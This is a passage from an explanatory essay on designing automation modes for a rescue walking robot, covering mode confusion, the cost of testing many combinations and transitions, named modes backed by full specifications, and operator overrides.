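Mode confusion leads people to do what would be right in a different mode. De Winter and colleagues report that such errors contributed to aviation accidents and to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and that they are more likely when there are many modes and when the machine can change mode automatically. If a designer gave the walking robot a separate veto window for every kind of ground and let the robot switch between them, the specification would be precise but would make these errors more likely.

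A robot with many adjustable settings is also hard to test. Suppose it has four options for who judges the ground, four for who places the footsteps, three veto windows, three walking speeds, two displays, and a choice of whether to pause at doubtful ground. That makes 576 combinations. Testing each for ten minutes would take 96 hours, which is feasible, but accidents may also happen during a change from one combination to another. There are 331,200 such changes, and testing each for ten minutes would take over six years of continuous work. A robot with three modes has only six changes to test. Engineers could save time by testing settings in pairs, though they would miss faults that occur only when three particular settings are combined.

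A fixed menu of automation levels may still suit some operators, even though several airlines have dropped their hierarchy of levels. Airlines select and train their pilots, put two of them in the cockpit, and give them checklists and help from air traffic control. A volunteer firefighter who uses a robot twice a year has none of this and is more likely to need the menu.

### Named modes with a full specification behind them

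A designer can keep both the names and the specification by making each name stand for a completed template. Operators learn the names and what each one requires of them, while engineers, testers and accident investigators use the templates.

| Name on the screen | The operator's job | Part of the specification behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Walks alone | Stop the robot if something looks wrong | Flat ground only. The robot halts at any patch it considers doubtful |
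| Walks unless stopped | Check each plan before the countdown ends | The veto rule for debris, with the clock starting on confirmation |
| Waits for you | Approve or change each plan | No time limit. The only mode allowed where someone may be trapped |

A defender of levels could fairly point out that the names form a short scale. The scale does no harm here because it ranks only one permission of one robot, so nobody has to decide whether the robot is more autonomous than a drug pump. Unlike "Level 6", the names also describe what happens if the operator does nothing.

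A single mode can handle some changes in the surroundings, so the designer doesn't need to add a new mode for each one. When the link slows down, a robot in "Walks unless stopped" waits longer for confirmation, and the operator's job stays the same. She does need to see why it is waiting, or she may think it has broken down. But if the robot reaches rubble where someone may be trapped, it has to change to "Waits for you," because she now has to act before it will move. The screen should show that change prominently, because automatic changes make mode errors more likely.

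Operators will sometimes need a combination that the menu doesn't offer. During the virtual contest, the car that Johnson and colleagues' robot was driving ran off the road on a sharp turn and had to reverse to avoid a building. The automatic method for engaging reverse failed because the jolt had moved the robot out of position. The operator could see what was wrong and engaged reverse by other means. If the designers had hidden everything beneath a single "reverse" command, the run might have ended there. The robot's modes should therefore allow small corrections, such as moving one footstep, without a change of mode. In an emergency, a trained operator should be able to reach the detailed controls, and the screen should clearly show that she has left the tested modes.

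The arrangement also creates work. Whenever a software update changes how the robot assesses ground, somebody has to check whether "Walks alone" still means what operators learned. A supplier may be tempted to change the rule but keep the familiar name, since a new name would require new training. Two suppliers could also use the same name for different rules, so a fire service that buys robots from both would have to compare the specifications.

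None of the work on variable autonomy or shared control described here tests whether people control a machine better with named modes backed by a full specification than with a plain list of levels. A designer could start with a simple test: show operators the robot's screen in a dozen situations, including a slow link and a second robot that needs attention, and ask each time what the robot will do in the next ten seconds if they do nothing. If they often answer wrongly, the mode names are failing at their main purpose, which is to help operators predict what the robot will do, however complete the specification is.
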